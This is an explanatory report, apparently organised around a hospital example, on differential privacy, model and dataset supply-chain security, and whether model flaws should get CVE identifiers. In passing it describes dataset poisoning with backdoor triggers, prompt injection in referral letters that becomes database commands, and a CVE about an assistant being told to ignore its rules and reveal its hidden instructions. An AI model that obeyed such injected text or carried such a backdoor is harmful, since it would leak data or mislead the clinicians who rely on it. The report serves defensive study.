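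Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that are true of patients in general. If the model learns from thousands of scans that a certain shadow indicates a disease, an outsider can apply this to someone whose scan was never in the dataset. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent model extraction, because someone can copy the model's general behaviour without knowing how any one patient's data influenced it.

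### Training with clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the result to update the weights. DP-SGD changes this in three ways:

1. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit *C*. A gradient *g* of length ‖*g*‖ becomes *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).
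2. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to every component of the sum, and divides by the batch size.
3. After each update, a program called a privacy accountant calculates how much privacy loss has built up so far. Training stops before the total exceeds the planned ε and δ.

Suppose *C* is 1 and three scans have gradients of length 0.4, 0.9 and 20. The third scan might be mislabelled, or show a very rare disease. Without clipping, its gradient would dominate the update, and an attacker might later detect the scan's influence. Clipping reduces the gradient's length to 1, and the noise then makes it hard to tell whether the scan contributed.

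The model also learns less from that scan. This is a disadvantage if the scan was correct and the disease matters, so the hospital should separately check a private model's accuracy on rare conditions. NIST's guidance on differential privacy warns more generally that some of these techniques can create or increase bias.

Larger batches help because the noise added to the sum of the gradients stays the same while the number of gradients grows, which makes the average less noisy. They also need much more computing power.

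The simplest accountant adds up the ε of every update, which gives a correct but very pessimistic total. Better ones use the facts that the noise in different updates is independent and that each example is in only some of the batches. Two accountants can therefore compute different values of ε for the same training run.

Attacks can fail even when ε is too large to give a useful guarantee. The usual proof covers an attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy update, whereas a clinic sees only the finished model's answers. Carlini and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, clipping alone weakened LiRA significantly. With the looser clipping limits, adding a very small amount of noise reduced the attack to guessing, even though the formal ε was very large. In one of their settings, this noise lowered the model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%, while four times as much noise lowered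 it to 43.3%.

A hospital could reasonably choose such a setting, but the protection would then rest on tests rather than on the proof. Caution is warranted because somebody may design a better attack, as has happened with defences against evasion. The hospital should report its ε separately from the results of its attack tests, so that nobody mistakes those results for a guarantee.

### VaultGemma

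*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and then released. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 processors. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise added to the summed gradients was 0.614 times the clipping limit. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker could therefore correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the training sequences.

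The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. It doesn't directly protect a person, whose name and history could be spread over many sequences. Each copy of a repeated sequence also counts separately, and the same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The simplest calculation multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies give an ε of 14, which guarantees almost no protection.

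The team tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about 1 million training samples and comparing the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some memorisation in this test. The result agrees with the theory, though other ways of prompting the model could conceivably reveal some memorisation.

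The model's answers are much worse than those of a recent model of the same size. The first three rows below are test scores from *VaultGemma*. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured how much of the models' writing was factually correct.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
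| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Factual score on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual score on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training accounts for only part of the difference from Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the older data and design of Gemma 2. The large loss on TriviaQA is to be expected. An obscure fact may occur in only a few documents, and differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one document, whether it contains a patient's address or the date of a battle.

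An option that needs less computation is to take an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only when training it further. This would protect the hospital's letters, but not the text the supplier used in the original training, which the model may already have memorised. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### What a privacy claim must state

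NIST gives the example of a software vendor that promises to make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025; NIST SP 800-226) explains how buyers can evaluate such promises. An earlier draft (Near and Darais, 2023) showed that two guarantees with the same ε aren't directly comparable if they have different values of δ or protect different units.

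A usable claim therefore has to include at least the following:

- **ε and δ.** These should be the totals for all training on the same data. If the hospital retrains every month on the same patients and releases each version, the privacy loss accumulates.
- **The unit of protection.** This could be a scan, a document or a patient. A patient with ten scans gets much less protection from a guarantee for one scan than from a guarantee for everything about her.
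- **The accounting method.** This includes how the training program chose its batches and whether *D*′ removes a record or blanks it out. For VaultGemma, Google used a standard accountant from its own open-source library, with records blanked out.
- **The assumptions.** The proof covers the procedure on paper, and a programming error can break it. It also covers only the steps that used differential privacy. The program that splits text into tokens for VaultGemma, for instance, came from ordinary, non-private development.

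Near and Darais compare this kind of programming to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries where possible. They also note that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. An attacker who can download the scans doesn't need to infer anything from the model, so the hospital still has to secure its archive.

### Other privacy controls

Differential privacy is one of several controls that a supplier may describe as protecting privacy.

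| Control | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Leaks of data that the hospital never collected or removed before training | Leaks of the data that remains |
| Query limits | Fast copying and large-scale searches for memorised text | Membership inference with a few queries; attacks by anyone who has the weights |
| Federated learning | The need to collect raw scans in one place | Leaks through the updates or the finished model |
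| Unlearning | Further influence of a deleted record, if it works | Leaks from older copies and earlier answers |
| Differential privacy | A large influence of any one protected unit, if ε is small | Model copying, theft of raw data, leaks of facts repeated across many records |

Data minimisation should come first, because data that nobody collects can't leak. The hospital can remove names, delete fields it doesn't need and keep only one copy of each letter. Filtering is rarely complete, though. Google filtered some personal information out of the training data for VaultGemma and Gemma 2 in the same way, but only Gemma 2, which it trained without differential privacy, showed memorisation. The memorised text may not have been personal, but the result shows that a model can still reproduce text from the data left after filtering.

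Query limits do much less against membership inference than against copying. With one query per image, LiRA identified 5.6% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Two queries raised this to 7.5% and eighteen to 8.4%, and more queries didn't help. A clinic checking for one patient's record can stay within any daily limit the hospital could reasonably set. Hiding the model's confidence scores blocks this form of LiRA, but some attacks need only labels. Carlini and colleagues left open whether those attacks work at low false-positive rates.

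In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own scans, so there is no need for one large archive that an intruder could steal. But the weight updates each hospital sends out are calculated from its scans and can reveal something about them to whoever runs the central server. The finished model can also memorise training examples, as any other model can. Hospitals can add clipping and noise to federated training, and they then have to state the same details as for any other claim of differential privacy.

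Unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model, for example after a patient asks for deletion under data-protection law. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the record, which is practical for the X-ray classifier but takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. Faster methods adjust the existing weights. Developers often check the result with membership inference, as Jebreel and colleagues note, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the influence is gone, because the attack may have been too weak or might have succeeded after a different training run. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. An outsider who saved the model's answers from before and after the change might be able to work out whose record the hospital deleted by comparing them.

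## How are the software, weights and data behind a model secured and recorded?

An intruder on the hospital's servers can copy the scans without querying the model and replace the classifier instead of fooling it. She usually gets in the same way as on any other network, through a stolen password, an outdated library or a malicious software package disguised as a legitimate one. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. It imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and stole data from the computers of people who installed it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation firm Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, includes this case among several others.

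Ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly and limiting account permissions, prevent much of this. But the hospital also has to protect its weights and training data, and an attacker can use the files that contain them to break in.

### Model files that run code

A weights file only needs to contain numbers, but PyTorch users have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. Because a Python object can be almost anything, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding it, such as "make a list", "add these numbers" and "call this function". The loading program follows them in order. An attacker can add an instruction to call a function that runs operating-system commands, which will run as soon as someone loads the file. The model may then work normally, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem.

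*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes how attackers can spread malicious model files through public repositories. The article's sample code is harmless because it stores a destructive command as text, and loading pickled text only returns the text. A dangerous file has to include an instruction to call a function.

"Weights-only" loading can refer to using either a restricted loader or a file format without instructions. PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, is a restricted loader when used with weights_only=True. It still reads a pickle file but rejects any instruction outside a short list needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and other simple objects. A safetensors file has no instructions. It begins with a table of the name, size and position of each array, and the rest is numbers. An attacker can still alter the numbers or look for a bug in the program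 that reads the table. But a safetensors reader doesn't follow instructions from the file, whereas a restricted loader is safe only if no combination of the permitted instructions is dangerous.

Neither remedy helps if a model comes with its own Python code and the hospital agrees to run it. Datasets can trigger code too. Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and datasets for much of the field, was breached in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the breach to a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing servers. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the breach showed that attackers can target a shared platform through the strangers' files it processes automatically.

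### A recommended safeguard that failed

PyTorch's documentation described loading with weights_only=True as safe. Ji'an Zhou found that an attacker could still use a crafted file to run code, and GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) published the finding as CVE-2025-32434 on 18 April 2025. The vulnerability affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and is fixed in 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Its CWE type is "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", which means rebuilding objects from a file without ensuring they are safe.

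The vulnerability affected people who had tried to be careful. Zhou pointed out that they chose this setting because they knew that loading without it was unsafe.

Suppose the hospital's register had the entry "Risk: downloaded models can run code. Control: weights_only=True. Status: closed." Zhou's finding would have made this entry wrong, although nobody at the hospital had changed anything. A better entry would give the PyTorch version, list every program that relies on the setting, and name the events that should reopen it, such as a new advisory about PyTorch's loader. Someone who read the April advisory could then have found the affected programs in minutes.

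The hospital could also keep a harmless test file that tries to create an empty document when loaded. Loading the file would show whether the setting was on, but wouldn't have revealed Zhou's method in advance. The register should therefore include a second control that doesn't depend on the loader, such as opening unfamiliar models under an account with no access to patient records or the internet.

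The same failure made a fix in vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on servers, ineffective with some versions of PyTorch. vLLM had loaded downloaded models with weights_only switched off, PyTorch's default at the time. Its developers tried to fix this vulnerability, CVE-2025-24357, by switching the setting on, but this didn't work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* (2025). A hospital that had installed the corrected vLLM could therefore still be vulnerable if it used an older version of PyTorch.

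Both problems concern pickle files. Corgea's *vllm*, a security company's copy of the original advisory, notes that most models now use safetensors, which isn't affected. A rule to load only safetensors files would have protected the hospital from both problems.

In January 2026, another vulnerability in the restricted loader became public. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026) reports that in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code even with weights_only=True. If the hospital had updated its register in April 2025 to require "PyTorch 2.6.0 or later", the entry would have been out of date within ten months.

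### Vulnerabilities in serving and agent software

An attacker can sometimes compromise a server without putting a model file on it. Some versions of vLLM accept prompt embeddings from users, which are arrays of numbers that stand in for text, and load them with torch.load. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off some checks by default on sparse arrays, which store only the non-zero values and their positions. A user could then send a sparse array with positions that made vLLM write outside the memory set aside for the array. This would crash the server and might let the user run code on it. GitLab Advisory Database's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) lists vLLM 0.10.2 and later as affected.

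Here a newer version of PyTorch exposed the problem, whereas updating PyTorch fixed CVE-2025-32434. Updating is still the right general policy, but each update is a reason to reread the register entries that depend on the updated component.

*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found such mistakes across the software around language models. It examined 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 projects between January 2023 and October 2024. About half (50.3%) were in the application layer, which includes web interfaces and agent frameworks for multi-step tasks, such as LangChain and AutoGPT. Another 42.7% were in the model layer, which includes training libraries and serving programs.

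The most common root cause, at 45.7%, was poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections. This very broad CWE category includes both unsafe loading and the pathname mistake behind the hospital's upload bug. The second most common, at 25.1%, was improper neutralisation, in which software fails to make text harmless before passing it to a program that may treat it as commands. In agent software, that text may come from the model. If the hospital's assistant writes database queries and the software runs them unchecked, an instruction injected into a referral letter can become a database command. The developers can correct the code that runs the query even if the model still follows the injected instruction.

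Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 300 had a patch. Wang and colleagues judged 8% of the patches ineffective and counted 34 vulnerabilities that came back. A supplier's claimed fix should therefore be tested as well as recorded in the register.

These percentages don't show how risky each kind of software is. About two-thirds of the 597 reports the team labelled by hand came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs in AI software, so the results partly reflect where those people looked. The study also covers only popular projects, and its data end before many of today's agent products appeared.

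Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, looked instead at what developers discuss. They collected more than 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and GitHub and trained a classifier to find those about security. It selected 312,868, or about 14%, although only about 1% contained an obvious word such as "vulnerability". They tested the classifier on just 100 posts, so the total is a rough estimate. They then read a sample of 753 posts and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Unsafe loading and incompatible libraries were among the most frequent problems. Problems with models and data, such as malicious output or leaked personal information, often had no concrete solution.

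### Expired domains and poisoned datasets

An attacker can also change the training data without breaking into anything. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten datasets that list image addresses with captions or names. If an attacker buys the expired domain of one of these addresses and puts different pictures there, people who download the dataset afterwards get the new pictures with the original captions. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and those who later download it see different images.

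At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. To test whether this was enough to do harm, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on the result. The model labelled a chosen image as a particular wrong object in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter reject a harmless image succeeded more than 90% of the time. The $60 figure doesn't apply to this particular attack, because the 1,000 images had to have suitable captions and the domains that hosted them would have cost up to $1,000.

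The team also bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. It returned only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. It also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. It publishes a snapshot of its articles for download twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when the software will reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and make a false edit just before. A volunteer may soon undo the edit, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring limits on edits and bans on offending accounts. They suggested that Wikipedia copy the articles in random order, or delay publishing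 each snapshot so that trusted moderators' corrections can be added.

To defend against split-view poisoning, the researchers asked the distributors to publish a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they received.

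The hash check stops the attack, but it also discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues compared the original pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, with what was at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash, so anyone who required matching hashes would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash just as replacing the picture would.

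Publishing hashes doesn't help unless people check them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their work had no hashes.

Other distributors have responded to individual requests for file hashes. After a user asked in *Data Integrity Checksums*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the company Together added hashes for its RedPajama text dataset. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer made a similar request, and a Hugging Face employee explained that the site already uses each large file's hash as its name in storage. Users can therefore check that a file arrived intact, but not that its contents were sound when uploaded.

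### A dataset's life, from source to deletion

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued joint guidance on these risks with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends ten practices, from tracking where data comes from to wiping old drives. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. It is not legally binding, but it's a useful basis for the records the hospital should keep.

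Suppose the hospital adds a public X-ray dataset to its archive. The first entry should give the source, date, exact version and licence. A licence may allow research but forbid commercial use, so the hospital has to know which models used the data. The version matters because datasets are sometimes revised. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a revision of its largest dataset, after Stanford researchers reported that the original contained links to suspected child abuse images. Someone who had recorded only "LAION" as the source could not tell from that record whether their copy needed replacing.

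The hospital then calculates a hash for each scan. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. In medical imaging, NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2* accompanies one of 11 CT scans that NIST published for a research article. Anyone who downloads the scan can use it to check that the scan is complete and unaltered.

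Hashes of patients' scans should stay private. Someone who already has a patient's scan could calculate its hash and look for it in a published list, and a match would reveal that the scan was in the archive. A successful membership inference attack reveals the same thing, but with less certainty and only by querying the model. The hospital can instead publish a single hash of the whole list.

Access rights should distinguish between reading scans, adding scans and changing labels. The training program only needs read access, so an intruder who takes it over shouldn't be able to alter the archive. The guidance also recommends sorting data by sensitivity and generally treating a system's output as no less sensitive than its input. At the hospital, the assistant's summary of a confidential letter therefore needs the same protection as the letter.

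Encryption protects the scans if someone steals a drive or intercepts a transfer. The guidance recommends AES-256, a standard method, for stored data. Encryption doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a doctor's password, because the system decrypts the scans for that account.

The hospital also needs a change log that nobody can alter without detection. The guidance recommends signing the original data, having the person responsible sign each later revision, and saving every lasting change as a new entry. If a technician crops 500 scans, the originals remain and the log links each cropped copy to its original. Before each training run, the program checks that the database is authentic. If the check fails, the guidance recommends aborting the run and auditing the whole database for changes.

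An append-only log is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. The guidance says older material may have to be deleted but doesn't explain how to do this without damaging the log. One solution is to store the scans separately and put only reference numbers and hashes in the log. When the retention period ends, or a patient validly asks for deletion, the hospital erases the scan and adds a log entry with the date and the reason. It must also erase the scan from backups and wipe old drives before reusing or discarding them. The hospital decides separately whether to retrain models that used the scan.

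Some of the guidance's advice on detecting poisoned data and weakening its effect is less dependable. Souly and colleagues' later experiments showed that adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, as the guidance suggests, isn't a reliable defence. The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance probably indicates an attack, while a slow one indicates ordinary drift in the data. This may work for crude attacks, but a backdoor may not change the model's measured accuracy at all.

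### Signing a model

An intruder who can replace the weights on a supplier's download page can probably also replace the hash shown beside them. A digital signature guards against this by using two keys. The supplier signs files with a key it keeps secret and publishes a second key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

Signing and checking a model works roughly as follows:

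1. The supplier's program calculates the hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and any code, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with the secret key.
3. The hospital's program recalculates the hashes from the files it received and compares them with the list.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the key belongs to the supplier it expected.

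The last step is easy to neglect. Anyone can create a key pair and sign a malicious model, so a valid signature from an unknown signer is little evidence that the model is safe.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The joint guidance from May 2025 covers signing datasets but not models, although the procedure is much the same.

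The hospital should check the signature each time its server loads the weights, because someone could replace the file after the download. It should also check the version, because an attacker could install an old release in which the supplier has since found a serious fault, and that release's signature would still be valid.

### Tracing a tampered dataset

Signatures and hashes identify individual files. The hospital needs a bill of materials to find out which models depend on a file. Two formats for this, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, began with ordinary software and now also cover models and datasets. An entry in either format can include a component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash. SPDX can also record that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset, and CycloneDX can list a model's datasets and the earlier models it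 came from.

If the hospital keeps all its bills of materials in one place, it can search them for PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier to find the programs that CVE-2025-32434 affects. It can search for a dataset in the same way.

Suppose in September the hospital starts checking its scans against their signed hashes before training. The first check fails because 300 scans in the archive don't match, and the training run stops. Staff compare the archive with monthly backups. The 1 May backup matches the hashes but the 1 June backup doesn't, so someone altered the scans in May. Staff then search the bills of materials to find every model that used the archive, and every model built from one of those.

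| Model | Where it came from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1.4 | Trained on the archive in March | Unaffected, because the scans were still intact |
| Classifier 1.5 | Trained on the archive on 18 May | Possibly affected |
| Classifier 1.6 | Trained on the archive in June | Affected |
| Children's classifier | Started from the weights of 1.6, then trained on other scans | Possibly affected through 1.6 |
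| Small classifier for portable scanners | Trained to copy the answers of 1.6 | Possibly affected through 1.6 |
| Letter assistant | Shares no scans or weights with the others | Unaffected |

The children's classifier would be easy to miss, because all the scans used in its own final round of training pass the hash check. It's on the list only because its bill of materials includes the model it started from. The hospital could determine whether classifier 1.5 is affected if the training program had saved the hashes of the scans as it read them. Since it didn't, the safe course is to treat 1.5 as affected.

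The hospital's deployment records show which clinics use each model. Until staff have restored the 300 scans from the May backup and retrained the affected models, they can return those clinics to classifier 1.4 or have radiologists check every result. They can also compare each altered scan with its original. If every altered scan has the same small mark in one corner, the mark is probably a backdoor trigger, and staff can use it to test all the suspect models. Without these records, the hospital would have to retrain every model or guess which ones were affected.

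The search depends on complete and accurate records. A scanning tool can automatically list most of the libraries on a server, but the training program has to record which medical scans it uses as it runs. Outside suppliers also make record-keeping harder, because the hospital's classifier began as someone else's general image model. The guidance advises buyers to ask for formal certification that the supplier's data and models contain no known compromised data, and to be cautious about models without such assurances.

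Many organisations would probably struggle with such a search. In Plexal and GCSCC's report, 78% of workshop participants had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The workshop survey had 18 respondents, so this is weak evidence about organisations in general.

### Valid signatures on harmful models

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. If an attacker poisoned the hospital's archive before staff first calculated the hashes, every later check will pass. A supplier may unknowingly sign a backdoored model. A signed pickle file can also run malicious code when the hospital loads it.

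An attacker may also take over the process that produces the signed files. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on Ultralytics, which develops popular image-recognition software. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in an automated process to publish packages under the project's name, and these packages secretly used people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. If that process had also signed the packages, the signatures would have been valid. Users discovered the attack by noticing that the published package differed from the public source code, and other projects that relied on the package soon found the same hidden program.

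The hospital has to test a signed model's behaviour as it would any other model's, because comparing files with source code won't reveal a backdoor in the weights. It should record each result with the hash of the weights it tested, because version names can be reused, so a file called "classifier 1.6" may not be the one that passed.

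## Do flaws in a model belong in the public vulnerability catalogue?

PyTorch's faulty loader has a CVE identifier, so a hospital can search its servers for the affected versions. Suppose the hospital's classifier is built on a general image model, and a researcher discovers that this model and those built on it mislabel slightly altered images. It isn't settled whether she could get a CVE identifier for this flaw. If she can't, the hospital may never learn of it, even if she publishes a paper, because its scanning tools look only for CVE identifiers.

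### The 2020 thought experiment

In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring and colleagues asked what would change if flaws in machine learning had CVE identifiers. They used CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause can be a coding mistake, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the environment. The researcher's discovery fits this definition if the hospital expects its classifier to resist altered scans.

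Spring and colleagues considered attaching CVE identifiers to either the learning algorithm or the model object, meaning the trained model that a developer installs. CVE identifiers normally go to mistakes in particular products, but they can also go to flaws in a protocol, a set of communication rules that many products follow. A learning algorithm is a little like a protocol, since thousands of models may inherit the same fault from it. But whole categories of vulnerability belong in CWE, and a flaw as general as "neural networks are easy to fool" seems very much like a category.

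Spring and colleagues asked about both candidates at each of six stages in the handling of a vulnerability. For the researcher's discovery, the answers might look like this:

| Stage | Identifier for the learning algorithm | Identifier for the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers already study such faults | Someone has to test each version |
| Report intake | Nobody owns the algorithm, so nobody clearly receives the report | The supplier receives it |
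| Analysis | Does the fault come from the algorithm or only from some models? | How often does the attack work on this version? |
| Coordination | Almost everyone who trains models | The supplier and those who built on its model |
| Disclosure | Has often happened already, in a research paper | A notice can name the affected versions |
| Response | Add controls and wait for a better algorithm | Add controls, retrain or change to another model |

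The model object looks like the better candidate for a catalogue entry because it has a supplier and a version number. Analysis is the difficult stage, because the researcher's attack might succeed on 5% of images or on 90%, and there is no agreed rate at which a model counts as "affected". Each retraining could also change whether the model is affected.

### NVIDIA's case against

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposed CVEs for models describe one of three things. Some describe bugs in the software that loads or serves a model, and NVIDIA would assign these CVEs to that software. Others describe tampering with weights or datasets, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain controls. The rest describe statistical behaviour that comes with machine learning, such as memorising some training data or being open to evasion. NVIDIA says this behaviour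 isn't a vulnerability under the CVE definition and that application developers should design around it.

NVIDIA compares models to databases. In blind SQL injection, an attacker can't read a database directly, but a badly written web page lets her send it yes-or-no queries, such as whether the first letter of a password comes after M. With enough queries, she can recover the password one bit at a time. The database returns correct results throughout, so programmers blame the web page for letting her run the queries. In NVIDIA's view, a model under attack is also working as designed, and the fault lies with an application that fails to control who can query the model or to detect hostile queries.

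NVIDIA proposes two tests for any suggested CVE:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

It thinks that the answer to both is almost always no, and goes through the main attacks to show why.

| Attack | Where NVIDIA locates the fault | Remedy it prefers |
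|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A service that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail | Access control and less detailed output |
| Membership inference and reconstruction of training data | A system that doesn't protect an overfitted model | Differential privacy or query monitoring |
| Evasion and jailbreaks | An application that doesn't detect or limit hostile inputs | Controls in the application |
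| Malicious code in a model file | The file format or the framework that loads it | A safe format, with any CVE going to the framework |
| Deliberate backdoor | The weights themselves | Checks on where data and weights came from, and perhaps a CVE |

The second test is more persuasive. If every image model that an attacker can fool had its own identifier, the hospital's scanning tool would flag all of them and could rarely suggest a safe version to install. Staff would soon learn to ignore these warnings, and perhaps others.

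The people who handle vulnerability reports already have too many to read. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 new CVE records a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At a public forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants said incoming reports had increased at least tenfold. They mostly blamed AI tools that search ordinary software for bugs, and complained of duplicates and false positives.

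NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored weights, where an attacker has compromised one identifiable file and other people can reproduce the result. The hospital could find that file by its hash and replace it. NVIDIA adds that checking the origin and authenticity of data is often a better way to deal with poisoning. But those checks don't help a hospital that has already installed a backdoored model with a valid signature. Someone has to tell the hospital which file is bad, and a CVE record is an obvious way to do so.

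NVIDIA sells AI processors and releases its own models, so a rule that keeps models out of the catalogue would suit it. However, it also publishes frameworks, and flaws in those would still receive identifiers under its proposal.

### Is the model working as designed?

NVIDIA describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This resembles only the first clause of the definition in the CVE Program's current rules. The second clause covers behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy. It is much closer to the CERT/CC definition that Spring and colleagues used, and it gives the researcher a better argument for a CVE identifier.

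The first test depends on what a model's "intended function" is. The hospital bought its classifier to recognise pneumonia, so the classifier fails whenever an invisible change to an image turns "pneumonia" into "healthy". It would never fail if its function were only to apply its weights to whatever image arrives. But a program with an ordinary bug also carries out its instructions exactly as written, and the bug can still be a vulnerability.

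NVIDIA's claim that such attacks apply to all models is also only partly right, because models differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them. On RobustBench, the same set of attacks reduced an ordinary network to 0% accuracy and left the most robust ones above 70%. Differential privacy, one of the remedies in the table above, changes how a developer trains the model, so users can't add it to a finished model as they would a query limit. A supplier can release a more robust or more private version, and users would benefit from knowing which version they have.

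Models resist attacks to different degrees, but a CVE record marks each version as either affected or unaffected. A supplier would have to choose a cut-off, say 50% accuracy under a standard attack, and a model at 51% would get no record even though it was hardly any safer. A hospital using the model would learn more from a published test result that describes the attack and its limits than from a CVE identifier.

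The database comparison works better for prompt injection than for evasion. A developer can't reliably make a language model keep instructions apart from data, but she decides what the assistant can read and do. A record about leaked patient files can therefore reasonably name the application that allowed the leak.

### The outcome and the missing patch

The opposing view is that a flaw should be judged by its outcome, whatever its mechanism. If a stranger can make the hospital's system call a sick patient healthy, it makes no difference to the patient whether the fault lies in the weights or the code. A note in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gives this view some support. According to the note, CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour, whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. MITRE therefore thinks the distinction between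 "control" and "data" may matter less than AI researchers suppose.

However, MITRE was writing about types of weakness, and a type can exist without every example of it deserving a catalogue entry. MITRE also observes in the same note that many public reports about AI products concern weaknesses common in all software.

A related argument is that users need warnings even when no patch exists. The catalogue already contains "No Action" CVEs, which cover vulnerabilities in cloud services that require nothing of the customer but may still pose a risk. Microsoft introduced them in June 2024 and Google later adopted them, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). Such records would be hard to justify under NVIDIA's second test, because customers have nothing to fix. They are only a partial precedent for models, since a cloud provider can usually repair its own service.

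A closer precedent is a November 2026 CVE record for OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. The record appears in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, a Luxembourg centre that responds to computer incidents. Any user with a login can tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal the developer's hidden instructions. The record lists every version up to 1.0.0 as affected and lists no fixed version. A customer who reads it can at least restrict who uses the assistant.

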